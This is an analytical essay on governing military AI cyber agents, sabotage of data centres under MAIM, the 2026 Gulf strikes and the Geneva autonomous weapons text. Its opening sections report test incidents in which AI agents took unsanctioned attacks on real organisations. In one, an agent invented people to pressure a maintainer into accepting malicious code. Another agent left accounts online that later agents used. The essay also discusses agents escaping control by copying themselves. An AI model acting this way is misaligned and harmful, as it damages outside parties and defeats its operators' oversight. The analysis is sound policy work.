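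In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to predict what they would do on a real network.

AISI had a similar incident during its own tests. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

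AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by permitted means. But agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. One agent left notes and accounts online, and later agents found and used them.

The problem persists in newer models. In September AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

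### How far the tests apply to armies

These incidents show that an AI agent can exceed its orders and that its operators may not notice for days. We can't infer from them how often a military agent would do this, because they occurred in tests by companies and a research institute. The models were solving puzzles, some of which had no solution, and several models may have treated the real internet as part of the exercise. An army would presumably name its targets, check that the task was possible and watch the agent more closely, because a mistake could start a conflict.

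Some of the test conditions resemble military use. An army that wants an agent to attack a network has to switch off the safeguards against doing so, connect the agent to real systems, give it a difficult goal and reward persistence. An enemy might also plant false information to mislead the agent, which nobody did in these tests. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to conduct a cyberattack, but an army would give that instruction. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is outside tests.

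### Dubber and Lazar's warning

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that an autonomous cyber agent built by a military could cause a catastrophe, and that researchers have focused on the wrong risks. They think such a disaster could come sooner than one caused by the future superintelligence that worries AI safety researchers, and be larger than one caused by the armed robots that worry military ethicists.

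They expect armies to direct these agents at electricity, fuel and water systems, because threatening a country's basic services gives a state leverage over it. A small state without nuclear weapons might also want a "cyber dead hand", an agent that would retaliate by itself if an enemy killed the state's leaders or cut off its networks. Governments that fear falling behind may deploy such agents before testing them properly.

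An agent might then escape control during development or use. Unlike a rogue drone, which eventually runs out of fuel, an escaped agent can spread copies or pieces of itself across machines in many countries, and defenders can't be sure they have removed the last one. Dubber and Lazar consider this the main difference between cyber agents and physical weapons.

In June 2025 they knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. They thought existing tools could handle every stage of an attack except the last, in which the attacker decides how and when to do the damage. AISI's later results suggest that gap is smaller, since a model has now completed a simulated attack on industrial controls.

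The argument about copying is weaker. The most capable models need a lot of specialised hardware, and running one on hijacked computers around the world would be slow and might attract attention. Dubber and Lazar admit this but regard it as an engineering problem that a rich state could solve within a few years. OpenAI's timeline of the Hugging Face breach lists no case of a model copying itself to outside machines. OpenAI could respond by stopping its own test runs.

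Despite their alarm, Dubber and Lazar don't think a ban would work. Cyber weapons are cheap, their use is easy to deny, and a state that revealed its tools to inspectors would make them useless. Code also leaks, as some of the National Security Agency's did. They add that a ban might make defenders complacent, but this point is weak because the Chemical Weapons Convention allows protective work and armies still train with gas masks.

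They instead want governments to prevent leaks of these agents and keep them away from proxy groups. They want researchers to weigh the risks before releasing dangerous models. They also call for better defences, and for waterworks and power stations that staff can run by hand. Their advice on proxies is also a restraint norm, though it restricts transfer rather than use. Governments may accept it more easily than a ban, since a criminal gang that a government arms with such an agent could later use it against that government.

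### Defenders need agents too

Any norm against cyber agents as a type of system would also deny them to defenders. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role* describes a Microsoft prototype that analyses suspicious software and blocks it without human help. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* lists a report that Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to defend itself against OpenAI's agents. A human team would have struggled to keep up with 700 attackers working around the clock.

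This is a good objection to a ban on developing or possessing cyber agents, but a weaker one to limits on their use. Defenders normally work on their own networks or with the owner's permission, as when a bank hires a company to test its security. A norm that covered only agents entering networks without permission would therefore restrict defenders very little, although a state could still keep a supposedly defensive agent ready for attack.

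The distinction becomes harder to apply if a defensive agent pursues an intruder into someone else's network. Attackers often work through hijacked computers, so the agent might damage machines that belong to a university or clinic. A counterattack abroad can usually wait for a person to check who owns the target. Some officials argue that cyber defence has to move too fast for human approval, which is reasonable for blocking an attack at home.

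### Finding out who broke the rule

A victim can see that somebody has entered its network but often can't tell whether a person or an AI agent did it. Speed is a clue, but ordinary hacking programs are fast too. Inspections wouldn't help much either, because the same model can write an accountant's spreadsheets and attack a power grid.

The operator may not know either. OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only after the victim went public. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts but missed its fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. Both companies had the records and wanted to know what had happened, whereas a government that received a complaint about a secret operation would have less reason to look.

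States therefore probably can't verify whether others possess or have deployed these agents. They could still agree to keep tamper-resistant logs and investigate complaints, and they might share the results with allies. The METR investigation is a partial model, since OpenAI gave outsiders more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But OpenAI invited METR in after the breach became public, and an army at war wouldn't invite a rival to investigate it.

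### Whether existing law is enough

Lawyers object that a state is already responsible for what its software does. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state answers for its officials' acts even when they exceed their instructions. It would be strange if the state could escape responsibility by giving the same job to a program. In an armed conflict, the usual targeting rules apply to any operation that counts as an attack.

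*AI In Cyber And The UN's Role* makes the related argument that the UN norms can cover AI without renegotiation because they focus on behaviour and intent. This is right for an operation that a state planned. A government that orders an AI agent to shut down a foreign hospital's computers has done the same thing as one that orders its hackers to do it.

Intent is a poor test when an agent does more than anyone intended. If a military agent on a spying mission crashed a water company's computers, the government could truthfully say that nobody had meant it to. Norm (f) may not cover accidental impairment, since the meaning of "intentionally" is disputed. In peacetime, the law on attacks wouldn't apply either. The victim might get an apology or compensation, but would struggle to show that launching the agent broke a rule.

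The rules for autonomous weapons don't fill this gap. The Pentagon's directive excludes cyberspace. The characterisation discussed in Geneva, which Lundgren and Wood quote, covers systems that can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life", and most cyber agents don't fit that description. A new norm would be most useful if it covered the decision to launch an agent that its operator can't keep within limits, whatever the operator intended.

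### Copying, targets or recall

A norm against self-copying would address Dubber and Lazar's greatest fear, and could forbid an agent to install itself on machines without the owners' permission. NotPetya and Stuxnet, which didn't use AI, would also have broken this rule, so drafters wouldn't need to define AI. But intelligence agencies use self-spreading tools and would want to keep them. A narrower rule could forbid an agent only from copying the AI model that directs it. No army is known to depend on that ability yet, so this is a good time to give it up.

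Neither version would have covered the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI launched all the agents itself and they caused trouble by cooperating, not by copying themselves. The Anthropic and AISI incidents didn't depend on self-copying either.

A norm that protects a class of targets, such as waterworks and hospitals, is easy to explain and applies equally to people and agents. But it requires an agent to recognise what it has broken into. Opus 4.7 attacked the wrong company because two names matched, and a military agent could mistake a hospital's server for a ministry's. Listing the systems an agent may enter would be safer than listing those it must avoid, because the agent would then have to stay out of any system it didn't recognise. Armies would find this restrictive, since they often discover the useful route only after an operation has begun.

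The 1907 mine convention suggests a third approach, based on whether the operator can still stop the weapon. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recommends continuous monitoring and "recurrent authorization" for AI systems in use. For a military agent, this could mean shutting down unless a person renews its permission at set intervals.

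An off switch alone isn't enough, because operators may not know they need to use it. AISI ended its runs within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned actions had begun three days earlier. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any point but didn't know it needed to. An agent that stops by default limits the damage even when nobody is paying attention.

Renewal has to involve a real check, though. An officer who had to renew 700 agents every hour would have about five seconds for each, less than the 20 seconds that Israeli officers reportedly spent on each name. A norm would also need to limit how many agents one person may supervise, or require the officer to review the operation as a whole. Stopping an agent also doesn't undo its work, so the 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's package would still have had it.

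Armies will object that an agent sometimes has to work where its operators can't reach it. Stuxnet, for example, targeted a plant that its operators couldn't simply connect to over the internet. A fixed expiry date, like the one Stuxnet had for its spread, would allow such operations while limiting how long they last. A short limit would also rule out a cyber dead hand, which is meant to keep working after everyone who could renew it is dead, and that is a good reason to have the limit.

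Of the three approaches, recall does the most to prevent unauthorised effects. A ban on copying the model would support it, because an operator can't reliably recall copies they can't find. Protecting certain targets would still matter in operations that go as planned.

The 1907 convention also required states to warn shipping about mines that were no longer under their surveillance, as soon as military needs allowed. A state that loses control of a cyber agent could have a similar duty to warn the owners of networks at risk. The warning would often reveal a secret operation, so governments would be tempted to stay silent. They might be more willing to give the warning privately, through a channel like the one the United States and China have agreed to set up.

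## Attacks on data centres and other compute infrastructure, 2025 and 2026

A government that fears a rival's AI can attack the computers it runs on, or their power and cooling. In March 2025 three Americans proposed that states openly threaten such attacks to stop one another from racing ahead in AI. A year later Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf, in a war unrelated to the proposal.

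### Deterrence by sabotage

The proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, to let one state dominate the rest. They think any major power would sabotage a rival's project before that happened, and that a government that knew this would hesitate to start one. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

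They describe a ladder of measures, each more severe than the one before:

- Espionage: spies find out what the rival is building and where.
- Covert sabotage: insiders or hackers quietly spoil the training of a model, so that it turns out worse than its makers hoped.
- Open cyberattacks: hackers disable a data centre's cooling or a power plant that supplies it.
- Physical strikes: missiles or drones destroy the data centre.
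- Wider hostilities: the attacker threatens things unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues regard physical strikes as a last resort and probably unnecessary. To make the threat less dangerous, they suggest that governments explain in advance which projects would provoke which response, and that companies build large data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill few people. They also suggest that states learn to distinguish a bid for dominance from a data centre that only runs consumer services.

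Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state attacks first, when its rival has only been building AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force.

The idea of bombing data centres is slightly older. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, wrote in TIME in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter" from the air. He wanted such strikes to enforce an international ban on advanced AI development, whereas the simplest form of MAIM needs no treaty.

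### Seeing the trigger

Deterrence by threat of sabotage works only if each side can tell when the other has crossed a red line. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing that line at "intelligence recursion", when AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and design their own successors.

MIRI doubts that anyone could spot that point. AI takes over research work gradually, so a company can approach full automation without taking any single step that would justify an attack. Spies would also struggle to judge a foreign model's abilities when its own developers often can't predict them.

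Jason Ross Arnold makes a related objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Satellites can photograph buildings and power lines, and customs records may show chips, but a better algorithm is invisible from outside. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model trained comparatively cheaply. A state that counts chips could miss a breakthrough like that. It could also see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and attack. Spies sent to check on a project can also steal from it, which gives both sides a reason to hide more.

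Inspections would help, and supporters of MAIM think the threat of sabotage would push rivals to accept them. MIRI finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it needs inspections to detect.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without their proposal. They expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to react. They add that vague red lines can still work. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

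The comparison with the power grid is weak. A blackout is visible to everyone, and the response would come after it. Under MAIM, the attacker has to act on activity inside somebody else's computers before that activity has any visible effect. The reply about time is stronger, but it depends on a forecast that nobody can test in advance.

### Dispersed and rebuilt computers

Even a well-timed attack might not stop a project. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a state can rebuild a data centre, move the training to another one, spread it over many sites or put the machines underground. MIRI cites Stuxnet as a cautionary example because, by one estimate, it affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed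 them but never halted them. This is modest evidence, because players in a game don't lose real data centres.

Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND goes further, arguing in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an attacker doesn't need to hit everything. The most advanced projects need hardware worth billions of dollars, in buildings so large and hot that companies can't easily bury them. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply of the best chips depends on a few fragile links. A rival could better protect its project, but doing so would take time and money away from research and reveal its intentions.

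They are probably right about the largest training sites as companies build them now. Whether destroying those sites would be enough depends on how the victim responds. A six-month delay is useful if the victim uses it to negotiate, but close to useless if it rebuilds in a bunker. MIRI would therefore prefer earlier red lines that outsiders can observe more easily, such as limits on making advanced chips or gathering them in one place. MIRI acknowledges that this would also delay some of the benefits of AI.

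### Escalation

A victim of sabotage may retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide that American dominance in AI was a smaller risk than nuclear war, and their threat of sabotage would then deter nobody. Mazarr fears a hair-trigger standoff in which both governments study each other's laboratories in near paranoia.

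*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that the lower steps of the ladder stop working as companies improve their defences against spies and hackers. Deterrence would then rest on missiles alone, which the paper argues is dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja think that the AI race causes the danger and that a known escalation ladder reduces it, because a rival gets several chances to back down before anyone fires a missile. They also say that MAIM can work even if the victim doesn't know who attacked, since the loss of the project is the deterrent. They are right about deterrence, but attribution still affects the risk of war, because a government that can't identify a saboteur may blame the wrong country or treat an ordinary fault as an attack.

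In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Karl Mueller suggests that China might let American companies do the expensive early work and then copy them. China would then have good reason to spy on American data centres but little reason to attack them.

### The strikes in the Gulf

The first well-known attack on large commercial data centres came on 1 or 2 March 2026, just after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. Iranian drones hit buildings of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the part of Amazon that rents computing power to companies and governments. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) reports that the drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates and a third facility in Bahrain.

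*Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) reports that the strikes started fires, knocked out power and disrupted services far from the buildings, including banks, payment services, food-delivery apps, transport and logistics networks, and business and government systems. Cloud companies usually spread a service over several nearby buildings so that customers don't notice when one fails. Damage to more than one building in the same country may explain why so many services were disrupted.

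The two accounts differ on the reason for the strikes. Balents calls them retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign. Buzatu places them amid claims that commercial cloud computers were supporting American targeting. The difference matters in law because a building's military use can make it a lawful target, while a wish to retaliate can't. Additional Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilian objects, although Iran has signed but not ratified it.

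The suspicion about targeting had some basis. AWS joined Palantir and Anthropic in 2024 to offer Claude to American defence customers, and Maven reportedly used Claude in the Iran campaign. Armies also have a reason to keep computers close to the fighting, because distance adds delay. But none of this shows that the data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain were used for military work, and Buzatu finds no evidence in the public record that they were.

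Balents writes that Iran's Revolutionary Guard later issued a list of targets naming dozens of facilities run by Microsoft, Google and other American firms. She gives no source for the list. If her description is accurate, staff might have taken the list as a warning to stay away, but a building isn't a military objective just because an American firm owns it. The Guard would have needed evidence about how the American military used each site.

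She also claims that this was the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres in military history. The claim needs the word "private", because Microsoft reported in June 2022 that Russia had hit a Ukrainian government data centre with a cruise missile early in its invasion. The Gulf strikes were plausibly deliberate, since they are unlikely to have hit three of one company's facilities in two countries by accident. Strikes on Ukrainian and Palestinian cities have probably destroyed private server rooms too, though it would be hard to prove that anyone aimed at them. The Gulf strikes were probably the first deliberate military attack on a major cloud company's data centres, which is a narrower claim than hers.

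Ukraine responded to the Russian threat by copying government records to commercial data centres abroad. This was a sensible way to protect the records, but it also shows how state and private data end up in the same buildings.

### A targeting system and a bank under one roof

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 servers. An army rents 300 of them for a targeting system, a bank rents 2,000, and shops, clinics and ministries rent the rest. The army's enemy wants to destroy the building, but must first show that the building meets both parts of the military-objective test, contribution and advantage.

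The targeting system directs artillery fire, so the building contributes to military action through its use. The army's share is only 3%, but the law sets no minimum percentage. The servers' function matters more than their number. If the army instead rented 4,000 servers to store recruitment videos, its share would be far larger, but the case for sparing the building would be much stronger.

Whether the attacker would gain a definite advantage depends partly on backups. If the targeting system restarts in another country within five minutes, destroying the building gains the attacker at most five minutes. That could be decisive during an assault but is hardly an advantage on a quiet day. A good backup can therefore protect a building legally as well as practically, provided the attacker knows about it. The attacker might respond by striking all the copies together and claiming the advantage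 of the whole operation, which many governments accept as the right measure. It would then have to justify the civilian harm at every site.

The hardest part is knowing whether a data centre is being used for military purposes, because, as Buzatu stresses, it counts as civilian while its use remains in doubt. Cloud software moves work between buildings according to demand, and providers hide those movements for security and commercial reasons. An intercepted message may show that a targeting system ran in one building last month, but by the time of an attack the system may be running elsewhere while a bank still uses the original building.

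The table varies the army's use of the building and the enemy's information.

| What the army runs there | What the attacker knows | Military objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, though the owner sells cloud services to the army elsewhere | A press release about the contract | No |
| Recruitment videos on 40% of the servers | Reliable, current information | Probably not |
| A targeting system on 3%, with an instant backup abroad | Reliable information about both | Doubtful, as the advantage may be too small |
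| A targeting system on 3%, with no backup | An intercept from last month | Not until the attacker has checked further |
| The same system, with no backup | An inside source confirms that it is running tonight | Yes |
| A targeting system on every server | The same inside source | Yes, with far less civilian harm to weigh |

On the public evidence, the Gulf strikes most closely resemble the press-release case. Iran may have had secret intelligence that would put the strikes elsewhere in the table, but it would still have to justify separately its use of force on the territory of the Emirates and Bahrain.

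American doctrine would make more data centres lawful targets. The Pentagon's law of war manual accepts attacks on objects that sustain an enemy's capacity to fight, which can include an export industry that pays for the war. Most other governments and the ICRC reject this reading. An enemy of the United States could use the same reading to argue for bombing a data centre that handles payments for American oil exports. The United States has more large data centres than any other country, so it has a lot to lose from a broad definition of lawful targets.

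### When the bank goes down

In the case with the inside source, the attacker still has to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. That harm could include two days without card payments, delayed ambulances and the loss of a clinic's only copy of its patient records.

Deaths caused by late ambulances count if a planner could have expected them. The wrecked servers of the bank and the clinic probably count as damaged civilian property, though some lawyers exclude damage to a building that has itself become a military objective. The loss of patient records counts only if data is an object, which states dispute. The two days without card payments may not count, because the rule lists deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, but not lost sales or inconvenience.

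So the effect that most of a city's residents would notice could count least. But in a long failure, people who can't buy food or medicine eventually fall ill, and a careful planner would include that. The strikes in the Gulf have at least made such failures easier to foresee, and after March 2026 no military lawyer can plausibly claim that it was unexpected for a burning data centre to stop payments.

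Outsiders can't easily tell who uses a data centre, whether the user is an army running a targeting system or a clinic. An attacker with a source inside the army's software team may still know only one tenant out of thousands. The attacker could roughly estimate civilian use from the size of the city and the number of competing providers, and should assume that banks and clinics use the building unless it has evidence that they don't.

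The attacker also has to look for a less harmful method, and should choose it if it would achieve much the same result. It could hack the army's account, cut a cable that only the army uses, or bomb the command post that receives the target lists. A strike at night would spare most of the staff but not the bank. Cyber operations are the most promising option, though an attacker may not have the access it needs in time.

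### Keeping the army's servers apart

Article 58 of Additional Protocol I requires the parties to a conflict, as far as feasible, to keep civilians and civilian objects under their control away from military objectives. If a defender fails to do this, the attacker's own duties still apply.

Buzatu wants armies to stop using large commercial clouds by default for sensitive AI work. She says they should use separate facilities where they can, and otherwise keep military data and models strictly apart from civilian ones on shared systems. She offers South Korea's dedicated military data centre as an example to follow.

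Full physical separation of military and civilian servers would protect civilian services much more than compartments in software. A software compartment may stop a hacker from reaching a bank's systems through the army's account, but it can't protect the bank's servers from a missile that hits the building they share with the army's. Putting the army's servers in their own hall with their own power supply might help an attacker with an accurate weapon avoid hitting civilian servers, but a drone that starts a fire would still endanger everything else in the building.

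Armies share commercial computers with civilian users because these are often better than anything they could build themselves, and available sooner. Sharing also offers some protection, since an enemy that attacks a targeting system in its own building doesn't have to consider the harm to civilian users such as banks. International law forbids an army to use civilians as a shield, but a commander can truthfully say that he chose the commercial cloud for its speed.

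It also isn't clear who should separate military from civilian computing. If American forces had used the Gulf sites, the Pentagon would have been the customer, Amazon the owner, and two governments that had not started the war the hosts. Article 58 doesn't bind companies directly. An army can more easily impose the duty by contract, paying the provider to keep military work out of particular buildings. Buzatu also proposes a joint process for governments, companies and civil society, modelled on the Montreux Document, a non-binding 2008 text about private military contractors.

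Small military data centres may ease the problem. Balents reports that AWS and the weapons maker Anduril jointly offer one for use in the field. A container of servers beside a headquarters is plainly military and does no work for civilian customers such as banks. The largest models may not fit in it, though, and the Pentagon's plans to spread computing power more widely could put more military work in ordinary commercial buildings. Separating military from civilian computing would be hardest, and most useful, in northern Virginia, where Balents counts more than 300 data centres close to the Pentagon and the CIA.

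### What India and Pakistan promised

States could avoid many of these questions by agreeing not to attack data centres at all. The nearest precedent is the agreement India and Pakistan signed on 31 December 1988 not to destroy or damage each other's nuclear installations, or help anyone else do so. It followed reports in the early 1980s, after Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor, that India was considering a similar raid on Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. The agreement came into force in January 1991.

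The agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear sites is short and has no inspectors. It covers power and research reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, fuel factories and stores of radioactive material. The two countries have exchanged lists of their sites' coordinates every 1 January since 1992, including in years when they had little diplomatic contact. Each reportedly left something off its first list. There is no known attack on a listed site, even though the two countries fought at Kargil in 1999 and exchanged air and missile strikes for four days in May 2025. India denied rumours in 2025 that it had struck a Pakistani nuclear store, and the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no release of radiation.

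The agreement avoids the dual-use problem because it protects enrichment plants whatever they make, so nobody has to look inside. A pledge on compute could likewise cover every data centre that draws more than a certain amount of power, whatever runs there. Such a pledge would go further than the UN norm on critical infrastructure, which restricts only conduct that already breaks international law.

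Data centres are a harder case, however. India and Pakistan have a limited number of nuclear sites and seldom build new ones, while companies constantly open data centres and rent space in other people's. Any lists the two sides exchanged would be long and soon out of date. The lists would also give each side targets if the pledge failed, though large data centres are hard to hide anyway. An attacker would also have less to fear, because a burning data centre mostly harms the country it is in, whereas radiation from a bombed reactor could drift back over the attacker's own people.

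A pledge not to attack data centres would be hardest to keep in wartime. India could leave Kahuta alone during the Kargil conflict because the plant was not being used in the fighting, but a data centre that runs a targeting system may help kill the other side's soldiers within the hour. An army is unlikely to spare such a data centre for long because of a pledge, and protecting these buildings would encourage every army to put its most valuable software in them. A promise against preventive attacks in peacetime is more realistic. In wartime, states could promise to spare data centres that do no military work, but this would mostly repeat existing law and again require someone to know what each one is used for.

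### A pledge removes the threat

Mazarr proposes a peacetime promise of this sort, in which the United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. He calls it a mirror image of MAIM. He accepts that such promises would not be enough, because the two governments trust each other too little. He would add better intelligence, continued investment so that neither falls far behind, and above all resilience, including dispersed, hidden and hardened data centres.

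Such a promise, if the other side believed it, would remove the threat that MAIM depends on. Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects to remain visible and vulnerable, and they warn against hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr wants to make them hard to find and hard to destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes deterring conflict by making American AI resilient enough to survive an attack. Mueller had observed in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that a state can't maximise both the protection that deters an attack and the vulnerability that reassures a rival.

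The choice between them depends on how superintelligence would arrive. If one company could go from a small lead to overwhelming power within months, a state that had given up sabotage might have no way to stop it. Mazarr expects progress to come in many uneven steps over a longer period, without any one moment when a country could impose its will. In that case, threatening sabotage would still carry most of the danger but bring little of the benefit. Nobody knows which forecast is right, and a pledge based on a slow transition would be hardest to keep if evidence began to point to a fast one.

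Drafters could try to preserve some of the threat by still allowing attacks on data centres that run fully automated AI research. But every attacker would then claim its target was one of them, and checking would require inspections that neither side accepts today.

A promise to forgo only physical strikes would be easier to apply. Hendrycks and colleagues consider such strikes probably unnecessary, so their proposal would lose little, and civilians would be spared explosions at commercial data centres. States could still spy and hack. But if *Against racing to AGI* is right that better defences will defeat spies and hackers, this compromise would gradually become, in effect, a complete ban on sabotage. A cyberattack on a power plant can also cut off a hospital, so the promise would have to cover attacks on the electricity supply to protect civilians properly.

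### Demonstrating restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Liam Patell and Oliver Guest start from the idea that a state has less reason to bomb a rival's data centres if it doesn't expect the rival to destroy it with AI. They ask how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it became able to. By restraint they mean this promise, which is separate from a promise to spare data centres, though states could exchange one for the other.

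A state can make a promise it doesn't intend to keep, so the paper proposes ways to make the promise believable. One is a costly signal, an action that would harm a state that planned to break its word. For example, a president could make a public commitment that would damage his country's reputation if it were broken. Another is what the paper calls a foreclosure guarantee, an action that would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten its rivals' survival later. The options include diplomacy, changes to war powers, and writing respect for sovereignty into the specifications that govern how AI models behave. Some of the stronger mechanisms depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

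They acknowledge that a consequence that looks serious today may look trivial to a country that has since become overwhelmingly powerful, so an aggressive government could pretend to be restrained until it no longer needed to. They add that American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if the United States gained from it. The next president might also want different things, as might the same president once he has more power.

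These objections are most serious if everyone is sure that the United States will get such power, but Patell and Guest think real rivals would be less certain. China may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States will get it first, or that Washington would use it to destroy China. It may also expect to catch up within a few years. A promise that eased China's fear only partly and temporarily might still prevent an attack.

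Hendrycks and Khoja disagree, writing that states can't trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them. They say Russia, for example, would take no comfort from an American assurance.

Trading American restraint for a Chinese promise not to attack would be lopsided. China could break its promise at any time, and Washington would usually know at once if a missile had hit a data centre. The American promise would matter most after the United States had become too strong for China to punish for breaking it. China would therefore have good reason to ask for something that took effect earlier, such as inspections or a limit on the largest training projects, before giving up the option of sabotage.

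## The autonomous weapons text agreed in Geneva, 2024 to November 2026

Promises to spare data centres are still only proposals. Governments have got further with autonomous weapons, which they have discussed for much longer. In September 2026 the 128 parties to the CCW reached consensus on a text about lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). AFP's report in The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), described the text as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

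The text doesn't bind anyone. In 2023 the parties asked their group of governmental experts (GGE) to write "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty, a declaration or something else. Consensus means only that no party objected, which is a much weaker commitment than 128 signatures.

### Three years and a late night

The group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text", a draft he revised between rounds of talks. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, had five sections: a definition, existing law, prohibitions and human control, testing and other safeguards, and accountability. He revised it in June 2026 and put the revision into a draft report on 7 July. He circulated another draft on 3 September, when the group had a day and a half left.

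At the March session, Pakistan's delegate recalled that at the end of the 2023 talks, delegates sat until one or two in the morning and deleted almost everything, according to a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Belgium's delegate worried about another "deleting through consensus spree".

The group had not finished by the evening of Friday 4 September, the last day, so in den Bosch stopped the clock. Human Rights Watch reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. Officially, the group adopted its report on the 4th.

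On the Thursday, according to another United Nations transcript, Switzerland had called the draft a minimum basis and warned that further deletions would jeopardize the whole package. Brazil said further dilution would be untenable. The group then made further deletions, but neither country blocked the report. With the Review Conference ten weeks away, they probably judged a thin text better than no text. But a state that wants to weaken the next draft now knows that it can wait until the last night to do so.

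### Which weapons count

The December version characterised a LAWS as a combination of weapons and other components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Under two notes, a system still counted if a person had set the parameters of its targets, or if an army could use it without killing anyone, for example to destroy objects.

The adopted version, as Lundgren and Wood quote it, describes systems that are capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". A few hours before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained that the words "is capable of" govern the whole phrase, including the manner of engagement. On that reading, the definition can still cover a weapon aimed at equipment, although a quick reading seems to exclude all such weapons. The group had considered definitions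 based on a system's purpose or primary function and did not adopt them.

On his reading, a drone built to destroy tanks is a LAWS because it can kill the crew. Phalanx is probably still covered too, since its shells or the wreckage of a missile could kill someone. Lundgren and Wood make a similar point about falling debris, and conclude that the characterisation is far too broad. Only systems that can't kill no longer count, such as a device that finds and jams enemy radios by itself. The scope narrowed between December and September, but by less than the new wording suggests.

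His reading is a statement on the record but not part of the paragraph, so a government that wanted a narrower category could still argue that "results in loss of life" must mean more than "might conceivably kill".

The other change concerns who picked the target. The adopted paragraph's second sentence apparently takes weapons sent against a "specific group of targets" outside the characterisation of LAWS. As in den Bosch explained it, a particular enemy formation that planners have themselves identified is a specific group. If they have only named a category, and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the system remains a LAWS.

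The Geneva text draws its line very close to the one in the Pentagon's directive between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It covers the Harpy, because the crew names only a class of radars, but not the Ukrainian drone whose pilot has marked a vehicle. American diplomats were pleased with the result and said the group had avoided including too much or too little.

### Use, but not manufacture

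The range of acts the text covers shrank more than the range of weapons. Under the December version, states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" LAWS that nobody could use lawfully, but they could keep the smallest number necessary for training and for developing countermeasures.

In den Bosch removed the paragraph on 3 September. Some delegations objected to "shall" because it is treaty language. He thought "should" would be worse because it might weaken states' existing duties. He suggested the subject could return in later negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal, and Armenia wanted the text to cover transfers and weapons that end up with the wrong buyer.

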